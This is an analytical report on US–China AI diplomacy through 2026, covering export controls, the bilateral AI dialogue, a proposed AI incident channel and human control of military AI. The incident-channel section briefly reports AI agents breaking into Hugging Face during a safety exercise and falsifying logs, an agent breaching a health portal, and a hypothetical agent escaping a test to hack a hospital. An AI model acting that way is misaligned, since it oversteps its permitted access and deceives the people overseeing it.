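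In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a Chinese-led body for international AI cooperation, SpaceDaily reported. Li warned that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would leave AI in the hands of a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's advances, particularly with developing countries, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The same day, the foreign ministry published its Action Plan, which called for a safety framework that countries would widely recognize.

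Xi warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session on 30 January, although many people date the warning to June 2026. The Party journal Qiushi published the speech at the start of that month. The session was about "future industries", including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and robots with AI. Xi told officials to prepare for "new types of risk", including technology going out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the abuse of data, so his warning was about emerging technology in general. Li repeated the first two risks when he spoke to foreign business leaders in Dalian on 24 June, but he also mentioned AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*.

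Xi's January speech included one line about working with other countries on standards and rules, and far more about winning. He wanted "extraordinary measures" to solve "chokehold" problems (卡脖子), the Party's term for technologies that foreigners can cut off. Qiushi (2026) introduced the speech with an editor's note about "increasingly fierce international competition".

On 1 June, the same date as that issue of Qiushi, *People's Daily* published the commentary that names the United States most directly. Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, calls it one of Beijing's clearest statements of how AI fits into relations with Washington. The commentator described AI as a "new frontier" for US–China cooperation and said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" dividing it into rival blocs. He or she also accused "some people" in the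 United States of using limits on investment, chips and cloud computing as weapons.

The commentary followed the May summit and echoed a call for joint work that Guo had made two weeks earlier, which *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) also reports. So Chinese officials can say publicly that China needs to work with the United States on AI, but they have done so mainly just after the two presidents agreed on something.

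Xi did not repeat the point when he addressed an international audience in Shanghai in July. The full text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), mentions the United States once, when Xi recalls that scholars at a workshop in New Hampshire proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years earlier. Xi asked all countries to keep AI under human control and to agree on a global framework "at an early date".

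He made his most specific promises to developing countries. China would provide 5,000 places on training programmes over five years and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. It would also build cooperation centres with six groups of countries to which the United States does not belong, including the African Union and BRICS.

The cooperation body that Li had announced, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), was also founded that month. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement with China. They quote a consultant, George Chen, who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain and India. The United States is not a member of WAICO, and China's decision to found it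 anyway suggests that Beijing thinks an international AI body can do useful work without Washington.

The Chinese government may still think it needs the United States for some tasks. It can train officials in Cambodia without American help, but a rule on how companies test the world's strongest models would achieve little if American companies ignored it. Outsiders can learn more from WAICO's founding about China's plans for spreading AI than about its plans for controlling the most dangerous systems.

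### Self-reliance at home and openness abroad

Chinese leaders pursue self-reliance (自立自强) in chips, software and models while calling for openness and common rules abroad. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and master core technologies such as high-end chips. He wanted a system of AI hardware and software that China could control by itself. He also called AI an "international public good" and wanted broad cooperation and help for developing countries. Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), covers this in the last of its eight paragraphs.

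Xi's emphasis shifts with his audience. On 8 July 2026 he told Chinese scientists in Beijing to speed up self-reliance to make China a leading country in science and technology by 2035. He listed AI and integrated circuits among the fields for major national projects and admitted that China still had gaps in original innovation, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). Nine days later, in front of foreign leaders in Shanghai, he praised open source and compared AI development to a symphony. The English text of that speech does not contain the word "self-reliance".

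These positions are compatible in principle. A rival that supplies a country's chips can use them as leverage in any negotiation, so domestic production may make Beijing more willing to accept common rules. Open-weight models also let Chinese companies share technology without importing any. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech that these models give China a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on Chinese AI, because the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives.

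If Schaefer is right, China wants to rely less on other countries and wants them to rely more on China. These goals are compatible, but they fit badly with Li Qiang's warning about technological monopolies. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia might reasonably welcome free Chinese models and still want American ones as a safeguard.

Joint work on safety is a harder case because Xi wants AI to be "controllable" in two senses, obedient to people and independent of foreign suppliers. If an American laboratory developed the best tool for detecting deception in AI models, a Chinese company that adopted it might be able to control its model more reliably, but it would also depend on software that Washington could withdraw. Chinese regulators would have to decide which kind of control mattered more without guidance from the policy texts.

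Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, sees a deeper conflict. He argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Party wants AGI as a "sovereign capability", meaning one that the Chinese state controls without relying on others. His evidence from the city of Beijing is strong. In 2020 the city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 city officials adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI".

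Johnson's evidence about the national leadership is weaker. The readout of the April 2025 session does not mention AGI. He infers a reference to it from the phrase "new generation AI", which a 2017 government plan defined to include mathematical models for general AI. He also treats a 2025 plan for using AI across the economy as an endorsement of AGI, although the parts he describes are largely about AI agents, industry and public services. Even if Johnson is right about the goal, a government can build AGI by itself and still want a rival's help in preventing accidents, just as the United States and the Soviet Union built their nuclear arsenals separately and then set up a hotline.

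### What China still wants from the United States

China's self-reliance policy aims to end its dependence on the United States, but it has not yet achieved this. China's most consistent demand of Washington is an end to export controls.

In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, divides American technology controls on China into three stages. In Trump's first term, officials mostly restricted particular companies, such as the telecoms firm Huawei. Under President Biden, they tried to limit how capable Chinese AI could become. They restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, then added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in 2024. Biden's officials called this a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies,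 but Cai says the range of controlled technologies kept growing. In Trump's second term, officials have also tried to get other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards.

Buying American chips and ending the export controls are different aims. The Trump administration has approved some chip sales. In May 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan described this as "selective, conditional approval". Its analysts thought Washington wanted to keep Chinese customers without giving China a stable supply of computing power. They also reported that China was very cautious about buying.

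That caution makes sense if Beijing expects Washington to change its mind and stop the sales, which it could do at any time. When Chinese companies buy American chips, they buy fewer from domestic manufacturers such as Huawei. Chipmaking equipment would be more useful to a government that wants self-reliance, because Chinese factories could use it to produce their own chips for years. An offer of more Nvidia chips may therefore earn less Chinese goodwill than American officials expect.

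Access to American models has become another grievance. In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it took both offline worldwide, according to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). The article compared the demand to Cold War tactics. It appeared in *China Daily*, so it is not a government request for access.

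In public, Chinese writers and companies put more emphasis on China's self-reliance. *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (China Daily, 2026) noted that Silicon Valley developers were building Chinese models into their products. The following month, DeepSeek released its V4 model, which Zhang (2026) presents as part of Beijing's effort to produce everything from chips to models at home. In July, Huawei exhibited a large AI computing system in Shanghai, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

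Cai thinks Kimi K3 shows that American controls have failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier, although Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that K3 trails the strongest American models. Cai also disputes the popular Chinese argument that pressure automatically makes the country stronger. Cai argues that controls raise costs in the short term and then push companies towards domestic substitutes. They lead to a leap in capability only in the long term, and only if China also improves its basic research and finds users for its products. If companies merely duplicate each other's work, the controls could make the gap permanent. Xi also criticized wasteful spending and "inefficient duplication" in research when he spoke to the scientists on 8 July.

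The claim that official Chinese policy treats the United States as a necessary partner is too strong. China would build advanced AI faster with American equipment and chips, but its leaders are planning for a future without them.

### Technology that China withholds

China has also begun to restrict what foreigners can obtain from it. In the spring of 2026 the NDRC, China's main planning body, blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI company founded in China. According to Zhang, the decision came days after DeepSeek released V4 and a few weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing.

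Schaefer notes speculation that Chinese companies will soon have to stop publishing model weights, even without the limits on overseas access that the media reported in July. Training costs are rising, a company can earn more from a model that it keeps to itself, and stronger open models are more dangerous in the wrong hands. Schaefer took Xi's praise for open source in Shanghai as a sign that Beijing was not ready to abandon it, but she expected stricter tests before release and tighter rules on what companies could publish.

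On 16 October, the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

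The draft is hard to reconcile with the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asked countries almost exactly three years earlier to share AI knowledge and make technology open source. The commerce ministry's defence resembles that of Biden's officials, who said they were restricting only a few sensitive technologies and leaving ordinary trade alone.

Chinese officials could answer that their rules would apply to every foreign buyer, whereas American controls single out China. That distinction matters because their main complaint since 2023 has been about discrimination and "exclusive groups". But if Pakistani companies get licences and American companies don't, the Chinese system will look much like the one Beijing condemns.

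These restrictions also affect the argument over who depends on whom. A government has little reason to control exports that nobody wants, so by drafting the list, Chinese officials showed that they think Chinese AI is valuable to foreigners. The list also showed that they may one day have concessions to trade for American ones.

### Does the talk of cooperation serve to loosen American controls?

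Sceptics suspect that Chinese officials talk about cooperation mainly to get rid of American export controls. The timing of the 2023 Initiative seems to be weak evidence for this. The Chinese foreign ministry presented the Initiative the day after the US Commerce Department announced tighter chip rules, the International Business Times reported. But Xi launched it at the Belt and Road Forum, a large diplomatic meeting whose date China had set in advance, and his officials can hardly have written the whole policy overnight.

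The wording of the texts is better evidence for the sceptics. In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to keep AI under human control, and in the next sentence he complained about "overstretching" national security. The *People's Daily* commentary had the same structure, and Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) drew attention to the conditions that followed the commentary's friendly opening. A government that wanted to use American fears about AI to win trade concessions would write much like this.

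The sceptics have more trouble explaining Xi's warnings to Chinese audiences. He gave his January warning in a speech to the Politburo. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), which describes this as an escalation in his language. The phrase is missing from Xinhua's English report of the speech. If Xi had wanted the warning to influence Washington, state media would have had good reason to translate it.

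This makes it less likely that the warnings are only a bargaining tactic, but it doesn't prove that Xi wants American help. He could be preparing companies for tighter regulation, or worrying about jobs and social order. He may also sincerely fear losing control of AI and want the export controls removed, in which case it would be natural to ask for American help and the removal of the controls at the same time.

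Other sceptics think the intended audience is countries other than the United States. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that American officials will dismiss Xi's language about respecting every civilization, but that most countries have no leading AI company and may like it. The China Media Project reads a *People's Daily* article on AI governance as an offer of fairness and order that hides the political drawbacks of the Chinese system. On this reading, Beijing is competing with the United States for followers, and American refusals to cooperate help it by making China look more generous.

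Both sceptical readings are probably partly right. The first better explains the demands Chinese officials make of Washington, and the second better explains WAICO and the training places.

China's reply is that American controls are the obstacle to cooperation. In June 2026, weeks after the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue, People's Daily Online (2026) accused American companies, institutions and politicians of "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation". The strongest form of the argument is that China cannot work on AI safety with a country that treats Chinese progress as a threat.

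China's conduct contradicts the strong form of that claim. It agreed to the dialogue in May and to the incident channel in September while the main American controls were still in force, and the *People's Daily* commentator argued that competition and cooperation could coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed arms-control treaties while the West embargoed technology sales to the Soviet bloc.

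A milder version of the argument is more convincing, because controls can limit what the two sides are willing to show each other. Suppose a Chinese company let American experts test its new model for hacking ability. If the model did well, US officials might use the result to justify adding the company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign firms on it. Cai says Washington is already discussing listing developers of Chinese models. If the model did badly, the same officials might conclude that the chip controls were working and should stay. Either way, the company would have good reason to refuse the test. Washington could reduce the problem without lifting any controls by promising not to use safety test results in export decisions, but Chinese companies would have to trust that promise.

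## What have the two governments agreed on AI, and do their accounts match?

American and Chinese leaders have jointly put three AI commitments on record. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their accounts of these commitments largely match but differ on the purpose of the talks. Since November 2026, American officials have also described understandings on "guardrails" and military AI that are missing from the Chinese account.

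| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks; objections to US technology restrictions | No second meeting in this series |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Xi affirmed the same principle | Little further cooperation |
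| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental "dialogue" | A first session in September |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue, to meet next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue, to meet next in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A session planned for 27 November, with no confirmation that it happened |
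| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: human involvement in military decisions | Xi: more coordination against AI risks, and AI always under human control | No published text on guardrails or military AI |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI took place less than three weeks after the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to hold them, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Both governments described the talks warmly and then listed their complaints. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against restrictions on their AI industry, such as the chip controls. According to Geopolitechs, which compares the two readouts, the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. China wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse.

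The choice of delegates may have contributed to this. The Chinese foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, not the officials who usually negotiate on AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that American technical experts were mismatched with Chinese political officials, which let the conversation drift towards politics and trade. Their explanation is a little too simple, because China's science ministry and internet regulator also sent people, and a delegation made up only of engineers could have had the same instructions to complain about chips.

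Six months later, Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House said that both sides had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two presidents did not make a formal agreement. Each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. They negotiated when and where to announce it. This makes the statement sturdier in one way, since neither country has an excuse to drop the policy if the other cheats. But it also means the statement changed little, and it gave neither government a way to check on the other.

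After Trump returned to office in 2025, his officials showed little interest in reviving the AI talks and dealt with China mainly over chips and computing power. World Journal reports that Trump and Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan that year, but the two governments still held no AI talks.

### Beijing, May 2026: a "protocol" or a "dialogue"?

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Trump arrived in Beijing five weeks later. On 14 May, during the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

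The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm the plan for talks until 19 May, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had "agreed to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. He said the two countries should promote "the development and governance of AI" together. In the remarks Global Times published, he did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

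A protocol would set out agreed procedures, whereas a dialogue commits the two governments only to meeting. Their stated purposes also differed. Bessent wanted to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, while Guo spoke of development as well as governance, which allowed China to raise its complaints about access to technology.

Bessent's aim would also be awkward for China. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so non-state actors can download them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on this point as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Guo may have chosen the broader wording with this in mind, or he may have used the ministry's standard language.

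The American side was not united either. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he replied "That could be", then said it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while competing. The White House published a summary of the visit on 17 May but, as Geopolitechs noted two days later, had still not formally announced an AI dialogue. So the first formal announcement came from Beijing, even though Bessent had promised more than Guo did.

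According to Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the rest of the summit followed the same pattern. Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the ambiguity suited both. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) bases this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, Guo based it on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and called the AI dialogue integral to it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). For Beijing, then, the AI talks are partly a way to show that the United States treats China as an equal, and they can serve that purpose even if they produce no technical results.

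### Washington, September 2026: matching texts

The United States proposed the incident channel. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, and chip controls were not up for negotiation. Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept, but both governments had announced the channel by the following Saturday.

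They had also held the first session of the new dialogue during a round of trade talks. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held it under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to a state television report carried by Wallstreetcn. Some later reports called the November session the first, including Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, which described it as "inaugural". The commerce ministry's account is more convincing, because the White House also referred to November as the "next" meeting.

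The foreign ministry led for China in Geneva, but moving AI into the trade talks put He Lifeng and Bessent in charge. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. They had urged both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts and to keep export controls out of the talks. He Lifeng and Bessent have plenty of authority and meet often, but they also negotiate over tariffs, so it will be hard for them to keep AI safety separate from trade. A quarrel over tariffs could easily delay the AI talks.

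The two governments' texts on the outcome are almost the same. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese commerce ministry also described an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. It put the next session before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Beijing kept its own term for the technology, but the texts otherwise have no important differences. Officials on both sides had probably settled the wording together.

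The presidents' own remarks differed more. In talks on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. According to Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), a Xinhua report, Xi wanted them to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", keep exchanging views on risks and benefits, prevent "misuse and abuse", and maintain human control.

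Xi got the exchange of views and a channel that could help with some kinds of misuse. He did not get what he requested about strengths, which comes closest to sharing technology. Trump told reporters on 26 September that he "would rather not integrate", because a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". He put the American lead at one to two years and said of the Chinese that "they want to stop our progress", according to CBS News. In the remarks that Xinhua published, Xi had not asked Trump to stop or slow down. Trump may have been responding to something Xi said in private, or to that month's American debate about a slowdown.

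Two days later a journalist asked Guo whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo called them "an important pathway" but said the UN should remain the main channel. Beijing accepted the American proposal but still held that other countries should help write the rules.

### How the incident channel might work

Bessent has said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning would therefore usually come from the government of the developer's home country.

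If an AI agent built by a Chinese company escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a hospital in Ohio, the company would first have to notice and tell a Chinese regulator. The regulator would decide whether the case was serious enough to report abroad. If it was, a designated office would tell its American counterpart what the agent was doing and, ideally, how to stop it. American officials could then warn the hospital and treat the break-in as an accident rather than an attack by the Chinese state. If the hospital noticed first, the Americans could use the same channel to ask whether the agent was Chinese.

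The two governments have not yet defined the trigger. VOA cites two recent cases that the governments might use as tests. In one, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. In the other, according to Australian officials, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

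Whether cases like these would lead to a notice depends on the threshold. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests unauthorized access by an agent as the trigger, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if it did little damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give officials practice and early warnings, but they might start to ignore the notices. With a high threshold, the line could go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked until a crisis.

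Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. The channel could still help when criminals misuse a model, because the developer's government may learn of the misuse before the victim does. Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both presidents should hear about it quickly.

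Chinese negotiators seem to have thought about these details too. On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the talks on what they hoped to discuss in November. As World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* summarizes the post, the two countries would first agree on how to grade risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. They would also keep records of past cases to learn how the risks develop. Yuyuan Tantian also called for China to take a full part in discussions of AI governance and for more countries to have a say.

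The post is more specific about reporting than the fact sheet the White House published a week earlier, though it is not an official proposal. It also gives escaped models as a reason for prompt notice.

Each government would need rules that make companies report serious incidents, and people who understand the reports. Triolo suggests putting technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In China, the internet regulator, the CAC, would be the obvious place for them because it already tests and registers models. But the commerce ministry announced the channel and He Lifeng leads the talks, so the CAC's role is unclear.

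Secrecy may be the hardest problem. A useful warning would explain how an agent escaped or which software flaw it used, and the other country's hackers could use that information. A company might also fear that an honest report would reveal how capable its model was. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods but will last only if the two sides protect sensitive information. They could begin with notices that give only the time, the likely target and a contact person, then add technical details case by case.

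The two governments have agreed to have a channel, but EconoTimes noted that by mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen, November 2026: "guardrails" and military decisions

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that at the next talks the two sides would compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Talks about testing before release would go further than the September texts, which mention only risks, benefits and incidents.

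Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, the Chinese readout quotes Xi calling on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI risks and keep AI permanently under human control. The Romanian report calls these "security" risks and Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) calls them "safety" risks, presumably because both are translating *anquan*, which can mean either. Coordination would go slightly further than the exchange of views Xi had proposed in Washington, but he did not say what the two countries should coordinate.

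Trump described the result in several ways over two days. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". On 19 November he also said he opposed strong regulations meant to control the technology and would not allow them. At a press conference on 20 November, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and then said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

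In May Trump had found guardrails hard to combine with competition, and in September he was reluctant to add any, so his language had softened. But he named no rule that either country would have to follow. Without a definition, "joint guardrails" could mean common limits on what AI models may do, or just be another name for the dialogue and the incident channel. The second reading fits the Chinese text better.

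Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement is not in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the meeting covers human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The leaders could have put something in writing, because they did so on a related subject the same day, when Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must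 never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Bessent's words also leave the scope of the agreement unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the last would let a general approve an operation once and leave the drones to choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

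Bessent may have heard a general statement as a specific promise. Xi has repeatedly said that AI should stay under human control, and an American official in a conversation about weapons could reasonably take that to include military decisions. Or Xi may have agreed to the point and his officials may have chosen not to publish it, perhaps because the Chinese military had not settled its own rules. The claim therefore deserves less weight than the September commitments, which appear in texts from both governments.

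The details matter because both armed forces want more automation, and a person who has three seconds to approve a machine's choice is "involved" but may not really be deciding anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

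### Did the dialogue planned for November take place?

The promised session of the AI dialogue was probably separate from the Shenzhen summit. Before the summit, VOA reported that the next round would take place around or during it, and Bessent said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. But in November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November, under the trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng and Bessent would presumably have led it, as they did in September.

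By early December, no readout or news report had surfaced to show that the session took place, so it is also unknown who attended, if anyone did. This silence is unusual, because both governments published readouts after Geneva, and the state-run China Daily reported the September talks on AI within about a day in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). If He and Bessent had met on 27 November, at least one government would very likely have announced it within a week. The two sides may have postponed the session, or lower-ranking officials may have met without publicity.

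Trade tensions may have hindered the AI talks, although no official has said so. On 25 November, Guo responded to reports that Washington was planning new tariffs on China and other trading partners. "Tariff wars and trade wars are not in anyone's interest", he said, calling on both countries to settle such issues "through consultation". Africanews, which carried his remarks, also reports that the current trade truce expires in January. He Lifeng and Bessent would have had to handle that dispute in the same week as the AI talks.

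### Is this about as much as the two countries can agree on?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship will allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both countries a strong reason to refuse limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting to go further, with safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

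Other analysts put more value on regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before something goes wrong. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told CBS News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make US–China stability more durable. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each government to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the exchange technical and voluntary, without trading concessions.

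These views overlap, since McGuire also says that dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. The three disagree about whether contact will lead to anything more. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might become possible after trust gradually returns. McGuire's argument implies that trust is not the main obstacle, because two well-informed governments that trusted each other's warnings could still want to win the race. In November, Washington tightened its chip limits three days before Trump praised minimum guardrails, which supports McGuire's point.

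There is still a good case for regular contact, because officials who have practised sending each other warnings are more likely to believe a real one. But the contact has to be regular, and twenty-eight months passed between the talks in Geneva and those in New York, with a different agency leading on each side. Neither government has shown that the next session happened on time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

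## Which AI risks worry Chinese leaders, and which do they think need American help?

In public, Chinese leaders worry most about people using AI to undermine the Communist Party or attack China's computers. They talk less about AI systems escaping human control, but they now raise the subject more often and have made more progress with Washington on it than on any other AI risk. They say little about AI helping someone make a biological weapon, although China could hardly contain the effects alone.

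### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is China's spy chief. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay on AI in a magazine of the internet regulator, the CAC. The essay names six risks, in this order.

| Order | Risk | Chen's examples | What is mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours and automated accounts that stir up conflict | The Party's rule |
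| 2 | Cyberattack | AI that finds software flaws and links them into attacks | Critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Stolen and leaked secrets | Foreign spies' data mining; Chinese users who feed sensitive data to foreign AI products | State, business and personal data |
| 4 | Technological monopoly | Blacklists of companies, technology controls, closed models | China's access to technology |
| 5 | Strain on the governance of society | Biased algorithms, misused personal data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Social order and public trust |
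| 6 | New forms of warfare | AI that identifies targets and advises commanders, as in the US–Israeli conflict with Iran | Military strength |

The first risk directly concerns the Party's rule. Chen writes that "hostile forces" can now produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and calls this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The fifth also matters to the Party, which promises order, but EU regulators would recognise much of it, such as the complaint that AI is developing faster than the law.

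The second and third risks cover cyberattacks, spying and leaks. Chen says two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new phase in which AI systems attack and defend against each other. He doesn't list ordinary crime separately, but he says AI makes hacking cheaper and easier, which would help criminals as well as states.

The fourth is more a complaint about policy than a danger of AI. Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using national security as an excuse to keep advanced technology from others. Lianhe Zaobao reads this as criticism of the United States.

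Loss of control is not among the six risks. Chen comes closest under the third, where he warns about "lobsters", a nickname for open-source AI agents that became a craze in China in early 2026. He worries that an outsider could take over an agent's access to a user's device, rather than that the agent itself could escape control. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the essay doesn't mention human extinction either.

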